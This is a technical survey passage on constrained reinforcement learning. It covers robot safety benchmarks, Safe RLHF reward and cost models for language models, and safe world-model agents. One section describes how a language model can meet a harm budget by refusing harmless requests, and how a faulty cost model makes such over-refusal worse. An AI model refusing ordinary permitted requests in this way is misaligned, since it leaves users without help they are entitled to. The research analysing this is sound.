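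Xu and colleagues prove that CRPO's guaranteed limits on lost reward and excess cost both shrink as $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of updates. For problems too large for a table of states, they compare this with an earlier guarantee for a Lagrangian method, whose limit on excess cost shrinks as $1/T^{1/4}$. Halving the limit on excess cost takes 16 times as many updates with the Lagrangian method, compared with 4 times as many with CRPO.

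### Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a common set of tasks for comparing such algorithms. Joshua Achiam, who led the work on CPO, was also one of its creators. The agent controls one of three simulated robots:

- Point, which turns and moves on a flat surface
- Car, which has two independently driven wheels
- Doggo, which has four legs and must learn to walk.

Each robot has to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box to a target. The obstacles include forbidden areas on the ground, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. By default, the cost is 1 for each step with an unsafe interaction. The benchmark has 18 tasks with constraints and 9 without. The layout changes at the start of each episode so an agent cannot memorise a safe path.

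Ray and colleagues set a cost budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode, so a robot could spend 2.5% of its time in unsafe interactions. They recommend three measures: the final policy's average reward, its average cost, and the *cost rate*, which is the total training cost divided by the number of training steps. A cost rate of 0.025 means the average training episode was on budget. They acknowledge this measure can hide oscillations, because very safe episodes can cancel out very unsafe ones.

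The table compares CPO with Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO, an older trust-region algorithm. The numbers are averages over all 18 constrained tasks and three seeds (training runs with different random starts). Each number is relative to PPO without constraints, and "excess" is how far the final cost exceeds the budget.

| Algorithm | Reward | Excess | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
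| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

CPO earned much more reward than the Lagrangian methods, but mainly by violating the constraint. It removed only about 40% of PPO's excess cost, while the Lagrangian methods removed about 97%. On the Doggo tasks, CPO's excess cost was slightly larger than that of unconstrained PPO. PPO-Lagrangian was nearly within the cost limit on those tasks, but its average reward was zero, so it had not learned them.

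These results contradicted the 2017 experiments. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO and suggest that the new tasks were harder. They also left out the cost shaping that gave the original CPO a safety margin. They tuned each class of algorithm by hand and warn that their scores may not show each class's best performance.

### Which approximation fails

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to the cost estimate. CPO's formula assumes an infinite, discounted sum of costs and divides by $1-\gamma$, so it cannot handle the undiscounted episode totals that benchmarks limit. In a simple test where cost depended only on an agent's position along a line, the relative error in the predicted change in cost exceeded 1, which is the error that predicting no change would give.

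Their alternative calculates how the total cost of an episode changes with the policy's weights by backpropagating through every step of the simulation. It keeps a linear approximation and a trust region, and they report that it correctly predicts the next policy's cost where the baselines fail. This suggests that the baselines' errors come more from their cost estimates than from the linear approximation, at least on the tasks they built for the comparison. The method needs either a simulator that supports backpropagation or a learned world model.

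Lagrangian methods use similar advantage estimates but come closer to the budget. One likely reason is that the multiplier accumulates past errors. Suppose the budget is 25 and the true cost after each update is 5 higher than predicted. CPO makes an update with a predicted cost of 25, and the true cost is 30. The next update is meant to remove the measured excess of 5, but the cost is 30 again. A multiplier would keep rising until the measured cost fell to 25.

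### Results from 2025 and 2026

The 2019 scores are now mostly of historical interest. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark of navigation and speed-limit tasks that many later comparisons use.

The comparison in *CSPO* includes CPO and C-TRPO, a 2025 method that reshapes the trust region so that, in theory, it contains only safe policies. Each table cell gives the reward, followed by the cost in brackets. The cost budget is 25, and each task has five seeds.

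| Task | CPO | C-TRPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 22.6 (26.9) | 19.3 (24.8) | 21.8 (22.0) |
| PointButton | 7.0 (25.0) | 6.5 (28.9) | 9.1 (24.1) |
| CarGoal | 26.7 (27.4) | 23.1 (28.3) | 27.7 (26.8) |
| CarButton | 0.85 (33.3) | 0.65 (34.8) | 0.52 (25.8) |
| Ant (speed) | 3,056 (19.6) | 3,043 (18.0) | 3,134 (24.3) |
| Humanoid (speed) | 6,213 (18.3) | 5,451 (15.9) | 6,415 (25.5) |
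| Hopper (speed) | 1,639 (28.1) | 1,597 (23.2) | 607 (22.6) |

CPO does much better here than in 2019. On most of these tasks it is within a few units of the budget, and its rewards are often similar to PPO-Lagrangian's. But its cost varies from 18 to 33, while PPO-Lagrangian's stays between 22 and 27. We would expect this if CPO's predictions have a different bias on each task and PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier corrects for such bias. C-TRPO is over budget on three of the four navigation tasks, so a trust region that is safe in theory does not guarantee safety when the cost estimates are wrong.

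FOCOPS had mixed results in the same comparison. On HalfCheetah, a speed task, it earned more reward (2,871) than either CSPO or the PID method, at a cost of 20.3. On PointGoal and CarGoal, its cost was about 31.

Mani and colleagues used a stricter budget of 10 on two Safety Gym tasks. On two walking tasks they counted every fall as a violation, which amounts to a budget of zero. Their method, SHAPO, modifies the updates of existing algorithms. It searches within a trust region for the small change that makes the policy worst, calculates the gradient at that worse policy, and applies it to the original one. In a simplified case, they show that the modified update responds more to rare unsafe actions and less to rare actions that turned out well.

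Adding SHAPO to several algorithms, including CPO and CRPO, improved reward, safety or both on every task, with five seeds each. It also reduced the number of falls during training. On the harder walking task, however, roughly 5% or more of episodes with SHAPO had a fall.

### Zero budgets and unlucky seeds

Rao and colleagues tested a budget of zero on 11 simulated control tasks, with an adversary that disturbed the robot. Their agent, JointSAC, replaces the expected-cost budget with a safety value based on reachability. One critic estimates how close to failure the current policy will come. The value that a second critic assigns to an action for the task cannot be much higher than this safety estimate, so extra reward cannot make up for a dangerous action.

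The experiments used five seeds per task and 300 test episodes per seed. JointSAC's average cost was at most 0.03 on every task. A safety filter also kept costs low, with a maximum of 0.35, but its reward was usually much lower than JointSAC's. On one version of HalfCheetah with a speed limit, the filter's reward was 1,152 and JointSAC's was 2,238. PCPO, a variant of CPO that projects each new policy back towards the budget, learned to walk backwards on the Ant speed tasks and had a negative reward.

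PPO-Lagrangian was unreliable. On two tasks, its costs seem to have varied so much between seeds that no trained policy had a cost close to the average. On the other version of HalfCheetah, its average cost was 153 with a standard deviation of 341, which fits one seed with a cost of about 763 and four with costs near zero. On a pole-balancing task, its average cost was 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.55, which fits three seeds that failed in every episode and two that never failed.

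The scores in *CSPO* are interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. They reflect typical performance well but can hide a serious failure in one run out of five. A company that trains a single policy for its delivery robots needs to know how often such failures happen, and three or five seeds are too few to estimate that.

JointSAC did not always earn the most reward. On Walker2d, it earned 2,870 to PPO-Lagrangian's 3,963, though PPO-Lagrangian's average cost was 0.25. Rao and colleagues' proof that their method is safe covers only finite tables of states, not neural networks. The method also assumes that the agent observes the full state and that designers can define a continuous measure of distance from failure. Both assumptions are harder to meet on a real pavement than in a simulator, where all of these tests took place.

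Low cost after training is also weak evidence that the agent did little harm during training. Ray and colleagues point out that model-free algorithms that discard old experience must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them. As remedies, they suggest storing past experience for reuse and learning a model of the environment.

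## Reward and cost models for language models

In the robot benchmarks, the simulator calculates the cost with a fixed rule, such as whether the robot is in a forbidden area. Nobody has a comparable rule for harm in a chatbot's answers. Researchers therefore train one network, the *reward model*, to predict how helpful people will find an answer, and another, the *cost model*, to predict how harmful they will find it.

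A language model is a policy that writes text in small units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The prompt $x$ is the starting state, each token is an action, and the complete response $y$ takes the place of a trajectory. Helpfulness and harm depend on the whole response, so both models give one score after the last token. The constrained problem is then

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] \le d$$

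where the averages cover the prompts and the model's random choice of responses.

### Separate labels for help and harm

Developers commonly train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to earn high scores. With a single reward model, each comparison has to combine helpfulness and harm into one judgment. If one answer explains how to break into a car and another refuses, an annotator who prefers the refusal cannot also record that the explanation was clear and complete.

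Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Safe RLHF*, asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The annotators first labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. They then ranked the answers twice, once on each criterion. They agreed on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they had to give one overall preference.

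### The cost model's loss

The reward model learns from these rankings through the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one answer to another depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(R(y_1) - R(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of each recorded preference. Adding 5 to every score would change nothing, because only differences count. This is harmless for a reward, but a cost budget needs a fixed zero point. Dai and colleagues provide one by adding the safety labels to the loss. For a pair in which $y_w$ is the more harmful answer and $y_l$ the less harmful one, the cost model's loss is

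$$L_C = -\log \sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_w\, C(y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_l\, C(y_l)\big)$$

The sign $s$ is $+1$ for an unsafe answer and $-1$ for a safe one, so the last two terms push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

Suppose an unsafe answer has a predicted cost of 2 and a safe one has a predicted cost of $-1$. The three loss terms are 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31, for a total of 0.49. If both predictions rise by 3, the ranking term stays at 0.05, but the safe answer's predicted cost becomes 2 and the total loss rises to 2.18.

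On data from the first round of training, adding the two sign terms, which use the safety labels, raised the share of pairs the cost model ranked correctly from 69.5% to 74.5%. It also raised the share of safety labels the model matched from 55.4% to 95.6%.

### Updating the multiplier

Dai and colleagues would have liked to require $C(x,y) \le 0$ for every response. They considered this too difficult for reinforcement learning and limited the average cost instead. They train the language model with a Lagrange multiplier and PPO, dividing the combined objective by $1+\lambda$ as PPO-Lagrangian does. But they update $\lambda$ on a logarithmic scale:

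$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, (J_C - d)$$

Here $J_C$ is a moving average of the cost model's scores. This rule keeps $\lambda$ above zero and makes it change faster when it is larger. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and an average cost 2 over budget, one update moves $\lambda$ from 1 to 1.02, or from 5 to 5.53. If a long period under budget has reduced $\lambda$ to 0.1, the same excess raises it only to 0.1002, so the penalty grows back slowly.

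RLHF also penalises the language model for drifting away from a reference model, a frozen copy from before the current round of training. Without this penalty, the model may learn to write odd text that gets good scores only because the scoring models have never seen anything like it. If $k$ measures the drift and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, Dai and colleagues subtract $\beta k$ from the reward and add it to the cost. The two parts then combine neatly:

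$$\frac{(R - \beta k) - \lambda\,(C + \beta k)}{1+\lambda} = \frac{R - \lambda C}{1+\lambda} - \beta k$$

The penalty for drift therefore has the same strength whatever the value of $\lambda$.

### Three rounds of training

The experiment started with Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that follows instructions but often gives harmful answers. In each of three rounds, the researchers collected answers from the current model, paid annotators to label them, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the language model. Before the second and third rounds, they also red-teamed the current model, attacking it with prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, and added these prompts to the data.

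| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 5,318 | 4,893 | 5,550 |
| Red-team prompts among them | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Labelled pairs of answers | 31,335 | 30,523 | 33,300 |
| Pairs with two unsafe answers | 44% | 21% | 6% |
| Cost budget $d$ | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting $\lambda$ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reward model: correct rankings | 78.1% | 75.7% | 77.3% |
| Cost model: correct rankings | 74.5% | 76.1% | 74.2% |
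| Cost model: correct safety labels | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% |

The cost model became less accurate at labelling safety after the first round, plausibly because the language model's remaining harmful answers were harder to recognise.

On a separate set of test prompts, annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% for the final model, Beaver-v3. When people compared the two models' answers directly, Beaver-v3's Elo rating was 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. The annotation cost around $70,000 and the training equipment about $120,000.

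The improvement can't all be attributed to the constraint, because each round also added new data. Dai and colleagues ran a more direct test using only answers from the first round. They collected one overall preference for each pair of answers and trained with ordinary RLHF. Helpfulness improved considerably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

They also replaced $\lambda$ with a fixed weight, a method they call reward shaping, and tried 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

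In theory, a fixed weight should be able to do as well, because the penalty for drift breaks ties between policies, as the bonus for randomness did for the delivery robot. The seven weights tested may not have included the right one, or changing the weight during training may have helped the model learn. The experiment shows that learning the weight avoids a search for a good fixed one, but it doesn't show that no fixed weight would work.

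### Which weights each loss changes

The reward and cost models both start as copies of LLaMA-7B, the model from which Alpaca-7B was also made, with a new output layer that gives a single number. They then train separately, so neither model's loss can change the other's weights or representation, and the interference in the earlier example with one shared weight $w$ cannot occur. Detaching a cost head from a shared representation would protect only the representation from the cost loss, because the head would still depend on features shaped by the other losses.

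Full separation uses a lot of memory. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticises Safe RLHF for having to train a reward model, a cost model and a language model. A single network with two heads would use less memory but could bring back the interference that separation prevents.

Training the reward and cost models separately prevents interference between their predictions, but both objectives still update the language model's single set of weights, so the policy has to balance them. Dai and colleagues add a third loss that keeps the model close to its original instruction data. During policy training, the reward and cost models only supply scores, so the cost model's own loss never updates the policy.

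*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps the language model's weights frozen and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text.

### Harmful answers within the budget

A limit on the average cost permits some harmful answers, just as it permits some dangerous trips by the delivery robot. The problem is worse here because a safe answer has a negative cost, whereas a safe step in the robot benchmarks has a cost of zero. Suppose nine out of ten answers have a cost of $-5$ and the tenth has a cost of 15. The average is $-3$, which exactly meets the limit in the last two rounds of Safe RLHF. The negative costs of harmless answers can offset the positive costs of harmful ones, so the amount of harm that the limit allows also depends on how many harmless questions are in the training data.

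Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace the average with a comparison of whole cost distributions. If $Q(q)$ is the cost at quantile $q$, their method, RAD, requires

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\, \max\big(0,\; Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q)\big)\, dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

Each quantile where the trained model has a lower cost than the reference model counts towards the required improvement $\kappa$. The weights $w(q)$ set how much each part of the distribution counts. Putting all the weight on the highest costs gives a tail-risk version based on CVaR.

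With equal weights, the constraint can still be satisfied when the tail gets worse, because a quantile where the cost rises adds zero to the integral instead of subtracting from it. If the cost falls by 12 across the best nine tenths of answers, the integral is at least 10.8, which satisfies the $\kappa = 10$ used in the experiments even if the worst tenth becomes more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee requires that no quantile gets worse, and they expect this to hold as training converges.

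The RAD experiments used a model with 3 billion parameters and three seeds. The cost model classified 55% of answers as safe before reinforcement learning and 93% after Safe RLHF. RAD reached 97% with the tail-risk weights but only 92% with equal weights. The tail-risk version was less helpful than Safe RLHF, while three other weightings reached 96% and were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

These percentages come from the cost model that also guided training. A fairer test used HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The tail-risk version gave the less harmful answer on 28.6% of prompts and Safe RLHF on 24.9%, with ties on the rest. The win rate varied by about 8 percentage points between seeds, so this difference is weak evidence that the tail-risk version is less harmful.

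Other researchers change different parts of the requirement. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes training on the average score of the worst fraction of answers to each prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets even its average constraint. The paper's own method requires high confidence that the model meets the constraint.

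Safe RLHF also covers only single answers to text prompts. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats a continuing conversation as an infinite-horizon CMDP and proves convergence for a method that fits no reward model. *Safe RLHF-V* extends the constrained approach to models that handle images as well as text. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) addresses safety during training by requiring every policy to satisfy the constraints, including the altered copies that the algorithm runs only to collect feedback.

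### When the cost model is wrong

All these methods depend on an accurate measure of harm. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that Safe RLHF's cost model is often wrong because it learns from comparisons. Even when two answers are both safe, the ranking term pushes the slightly worse one towards a higher cost. With $K$ answers to a prompt there are $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons but only $K$ safety labels, so they argue that the rankings can outweigh the labels. In their example, five answers to a prompt are enough for a safe one to get a positive cost.

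Their calculation counts each label once, whereas the loss in *Safe RLHF* includes both labels in every pair. This changes the result. Suppose the safest answer has a cost of $-0.9$, as in their example. With one label term for each comparison, the best cost for the other safe answer is the solution of

$$\sigma(C_2) = \sigma(-0.9 - C_2)$$

which is $C_2 = -0.45$, however many comparisons there are. The ranking term does raise the cost of the safe answer, but it does not push it above zero.

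On 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data, Pandit and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF cost model flagged all 534 unsafe answers as unsafe, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. Their own cost model, trained on the same data with safety labels alone, missed 8 unsafe answers and flagged 22 safe ones. They blame the Safe RLHF model's false alarms on sensitivity to alarming words. For example, when a user writing a novel asked about picking a lock, the model rated an answer that recommended calling a locksmith as unsafe.

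These numbers imply an accuracy of 58%, far below the 85% to 96% that Dai and colleagues reported. A badly placed threshold would produce the same pattern by flagging nearly everything and missing nothing. The two groups also disagree about the remedy. Dai and colleagues found that using a safety classifier's output as the cost improved harmlessness much less than their combined loss did.

The question also matters for later research, because *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still takes its two signals from reward and cost models that the Safe RLHF team released.

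Pandit and colleagues' method, CS-RLHF, combines a new cost model with a fixed penalty on the excess. They trained the cost model on 2,500 answers labelled as safe or unsafe, and it outputs a number between 0 and 1. The policy then maximises

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

This penalty has a kink, so it can match a constraint exactly at a finite weight. Their theorem states that the best policy exceeds the budget by at most $\varepsilon$ if $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$. A policy that exceeds the budget by more than $\varepsilon$ scores less than $R_{\max} - \lambda\varepsilon \le 0$, while the best policy within the budget scores at least 0. This lower bound of 0 holds only if the within-budget policy's average reward is non-negative. If rewards can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, as the theorem's conditions allow, $\lambda$ may have to be twice as large.

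The "certifiable" guarantee applies only to the optimal policy and to the average score from the cost model, so it permits individual harmful answers and cannot correct a faulty cost model. The required weight $\lambda$ can also be very large. With $R_{\max} = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it must be at least 1,000. Pandit and colleagues used a moderate weight chosen by experiment.

To separate the effects of their two changes, they trained four language models and asked people to judge the answers:

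| Cost model | Policy objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Lagrange multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty on excess | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Lagrange multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty on excess | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The new cost model helped more than the new penalty, and using both helped far more than the two separate gains added together. But the prompts came from the team's own collection, which resembles their cost model's training data. In a larger human comparison on 1,172 of the team's prompts, CS-RLHF's win rate against Safe RLHF was 59% for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, counting ties as half a win.

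### Safety by refusing

A model can easily satisfy a harm budget by refusing every request. Only the reward discourages these refusals, and a large weight on cost can override it. When Pandit and colleagues set this weight, $\lambda$, to 30, their cost model classified every answer as safe, but many answers became much less helpful.

A cost model that flags harmless answers makes this worse, because refusing may then be the only way to stay within the budget. If refusals have very negative costs, refusing more harmless questions also lowers the average cost, which leaves room for harmful answers elsewhere. Testing therefore has to include harmless questions that sound dangerous. XSTest, a benchmark that Pandit and colleagues used, has 250 of these and 200 harmful questions.

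### Projecting the safety gradient

Safety training can also damage abilities unrelated to harm. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, attribute part of this damage to gradients that change weights other abilities depend on. Their method, OGPSA, removes part of the safety gradient before each update. It treats safety as the objective and preserving general abilities as the constraint, and it has no cost budget or multiplier.

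The method calculates the gradients of ordinary training losses on small sets of reference data, such as examples of helpful and truthful answers. These gradients span a subspace of directions in which a small step would change the reference losses. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span this subspace, the projected safety gradient is

$$\tilde g = g - U\,(U^\top g)$$

For example, if the safety gradient is $(3, 4)$ and the only reference gradient points along the first axis, the projected gradient is $(0, 4)$. A small step in this direction still improves safety and leaves the reference loss unchanged to first order. The projection removes the first component even when it would have improved the reference loss, so it discards some useful updates as well as harmful ones.

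Sun and colleagues tested the method on two models already trained to follow instructions. The table shows results after supervised safety training followed by training on preferences. StrongReject and WildChat measure safety, IFEval measures instruction following, and SimpleQA and MMLU measure knowledge. Higher scores are better on all five.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B: before | Safety training | With projection | Llama3.1-8B: before | Safety training | With projection |
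|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| WildChat | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 |
| IFEval | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| SimpleQA | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| MMLU | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |

On Qwen, the projection restored nearly all of the lost ability to follow instructions, with little effect on safety. On Llama, it restored about 60% of the lost ability but considerably reduced safety on WildChat.

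Sun and colleagues also report an average gain over ten benchmarks, which rose from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama. This figure averages relative changes, so benchmarks with very low scores have a large influence on it. SimpleQA accounts for about 86% of the improvement on Qwen and more than 100% on Llama, although its score rose by only 2.5 and 3 percentage points, respectively. The gains on IFEval are better evidence that the method works.

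The projection lengthened supervised safety training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Training with 10,000 general examples mixed in took 4 hours 5 minutes. The reference gradients also go out of date as the weights change. In preference training on Qwen, the SimpleQA score was 3.35 when Sun and colleagues recalculated the gradients every five steps, and 1.5 when they calculated them only once.

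The choice of reference data also affects the results. The SimpleQA score was 1.94 with only helpfulness examples and 3.17 with only truthfulness examples. The method protects only the abilities that its designers included in the reference data, and this protection is exact only for very small steps.

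## World models that predict cost

An agent with a world model can learn from many of its unsafe experiences in imagination, where they harm nobody. It therefore needs fewer real steps and does less harm while it learns.

LAMBDA, the world-model agent from As and colleagues, incurred much less total cost than PPO-Lagrangian when training on PointGoal1, a Safety Gym navigation task, because it took fewer real steps (steps in the simulator rather than in the learned model). LAMBDA trained for 1 million real steps at an average cost of 0.034 per step. The published scores imply a slightly lower rate for PPO-Lagrangian, about 0.030, but it trained for 10 million steps. The total cost of training was therefore about 34,000 for LAMBDA and 300,000 for PPO-Lagrangian. LAMBDA made up for its fewer real steps with imagined experience, about 12 million steps for each real episode.

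Both rates are above the budget of 25 per 1,000 steps, or 0.025 per step. During training, the world model greatly reduced harm but did not keep the agent within budget.

### One training cycle

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, added a cost head and a cost critic to DreamerV3. The version of their agent that trains its policy in imagination repeats this cycle:

1. The agent draws 64 recorded sequences of 16 steps from its replay buffer, a store of past experience. Each step includes the observation, action, reward and cost.
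2. It updates the world model, including the cost head, to predict these recordings better.
3. The encoder turns the recorded observations into latent states. Starting from these, the policy and the latent dynamics imagine 15 steps, and the heads predict the reward and cost of each.
4. The reward critic and the cost critic learn from the imagined trajectories.
5. The policy learns to increase predicted reward and reduce predicted cost, using an augmented Lagrangian to weigh one against the other.
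6. The agent updates the multiplier $\lambda$ from the predicted cost.
7. The agent runs the policy in the real environment for an episode and adds the recording to the buffer.

The cost critic matters because a hazard may lie more than 15 steps ahead. Its training target works backwards from the end of the imagined trajectory, at step $H$:

$$C_H = V_c(s_H), \qquad C_t = \hat c_t + \gamma \big( (1-m)\, V_c(s_{t+1}) + m\, C_{t+1} \big)$$

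Here $\hat c_t$ is the predicted cost, $V_c$ is the critic's current estimate, and $m = 0.95$ sets how much the target relies on the imagined trajectory. Suppose the critic's estimate for the next state is 0.2, but the imagined trajectory from there includes a collision, so $C_{t+1} = 1$. If the current step has no cost and $\gamma$ is close to 1, the target is about 0.96. The critic therefore learns to predict the collision one step earlier.

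Safe SLAC, the agent from Hogewind and colleagues, trains its actor and critics on the latent states of recorded experience instead of on imagined trajectories. Its world model therefore mainly compresses images and keeps track of what is out of sight. This saves computing time. On PointGoal1, 1 million steps took 10 hours 14 minutes with Safe SLAC and 13 hours 20 minutes with LAMBDA.

### The cost loss inside the world-model loss

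In step 2, SafeDreamer minimises a sum of five terms over the recorded steps:

$$L = \sum_t \Big( \alpha_q \,\text{KL}\big[z_t \,\|\, \text{sg}(\hat z_t)\big] + \alpha_p \,\text{KL}\big[\text{sg}(z_t) \,\|\, \hat z_t\big] - \beta_o \ln O(x_t \mid s_t) - \beta_r \ln R(r_t \mid s_t) - \beta_c \ln C(c_t \mid s_t) \Big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the latent state, which includes the encoder's code $z_t$, and $\hat z_t$ is the latent dynamics' prediction of that code.

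- The first term, with weight 0.1, moves the encoder's codes towards the predictions, which makes the codes easier to predict.
- The second, with weight 0.5, moves the predictions towards the codes.
- The third is the reconstruction loss. It is large when the decoder gives the recorded observation $x_t$ a low probability.
- The fourth does the same for the reward.
- The fifth is the cost loss. If the head gives a probability of 0.1 to a collision that happened, this term is 2.3. At a probability of 0.9 it is only 0.1.

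The last three all have a weight of 1.

The stop-gradient, sg, passes a value forward but sends no gradient back. SafeDreamer uses it in the first two terms so that each changes only one side of the comparison. The cost term has no stop-gradient, and $s_t$ contains the encoder's output, so the cost loss trains the encoder as well as the cost head. This is joint training, as in the toy example where both losses change the shared weight $w$.

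Safe SLAC's loss has the same structure, with a single KL term and no separate weights:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t -\log p(x_t \mid s_t) - \log p(r_t \mid s_t) - \log p(c_t \mid s_t) + \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)\Big]$$

The distribution $q$ comes from the encoder and $p$ from the latent dynamics. Here too the cost loss trains the encoder. Hogewind and colleagues added this loss to get information about safety into the latent state.

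Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, use joint training for teams of agents and give a fuller reason for it. They argue that without a cost term, nothing trains the latent state to encode cost, so the cost critic would lack the information it needs. This is plausible, but the reconstruction loss may already preserve that information. The SafeDreamer and Safe SLAC experiments don't show whether the cost term is needed, because neither team tried a cost head that learns without changing the encoder.

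### LAMBDA's pessimism about cost

A single world model gives one prediction of the cost and no indication of how far off it might be. LAMBDA therefore keeps an approximate probability distribution over the model's weights, based on how they vary in the course of training. For each update it draws five sets of weights, which amount to five slightly different world models, and runs the same policy in each from the same starting state. It then uses the highest of the five cost estimates for the constraint and the highest of the five reward estimates for the objective:

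$$\max_\pi \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} J_R(\pi, p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} J_C(\pi, p) \le d$$

$\mathcal{P}$ is the set of plausible models. The two maxima can come from different models.

Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 1, and the five models predict costs of 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.3 for a route through a market. The average, 0.6, is within the budget, but the maximum, 1.3, exceeds it, so the robot learns to avoid the market. If more data brings all five predictions close to 0.6, the route becomes acceptable. In the meantime, the robot has a reason to explore because it is optimistic about reward.

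LAMBDA trained on six Safety Gym tasks from small camera images and finished within the cost budget of 25 on all of them, with costs from 9.1 to 23.1. Its reward averaged 1.53 times that of PPO without constraints, largely because the ratio was 5.4 on the task with the four-legged Doggo robot. On the other five tasks, LAMBDA averaged 0.75 times PPO's reward, compared with 0.38 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.98 for CPO, which went over budget on all five. LAMBDA learned almost nothing on PointPush1, in which the robot pushes a box that hides the goal from its camera. It solved the task when the researchers made the box partly transparent.

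To test whether using the highest estimates helped, As and colleagues replaced them with an average over the five models. The resulting policies were less safe and earned less reward, and the agent failed to learn the PointButton1 task. The change removed both optimism and pessimism, so it doesn't show how much pessimism alone contributed.

Hogewind and colleagues object that pessimism leaves part of the budget unused. On PointGoal2, LAMBDA's final cost was only 9.1. Safe SLAC needed about 40% more real steps to match LAMBDA's reward, but it kept improving after LAMBDA's levelled off.

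### SafeDreamer's planner and policy

SafeDreamer relies on one world model and can use it in two ways. It can train a policy in imagination, as in the cycle above, or it can plan before each action. The planner uses the constrained cross-entropy method:

1. Sample 500 sequences of 15 actions from a normal distribution and predict the reward and cost of each with the world model.
2. Scale each predicted cost up to a whole episode, by dividing it by 15 and multiplying by the episode length. A sequence counts as safe if the result is below the cost limit.
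3. If there are enough safe sequences, keep those with the highest predicted reward. If not, keep the sequences with the lowest predicted cost.
4. Fit a new normal distribution to the sequences kept, and start again from step 1.

After six rounds, the agent takes the first action of a sequence from the final distribution.

Huang and colleagues set the limit at 2 for the image tasks. Episodes last 1,000 steps, so the average predicted cost has to be below 0.002 per step. They did not use a limit of 0 because the cost head often predicts a very small positive cost even in a completely safe state. With a limit of 0, the planner might never find a sequence that counts as safe, and would then only minimise cost.

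The planner can miss a hazard that is more than 15 steps away. A second version therefore ranks the safe sequences by predicted reward minus $\lambda$ times a longer-term cost estimate, which includes the cost critic's output. It sets $\lambda$ from real episodes with the PID rule.

Neither approach was better on every task. Planning earned more reward on PointButton1, where obstacles move around. On PointPush1, the trained policy learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box and push it quickly, a technique the planner had difficulty finding among its short random sequences.

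### SafeDreamer's results

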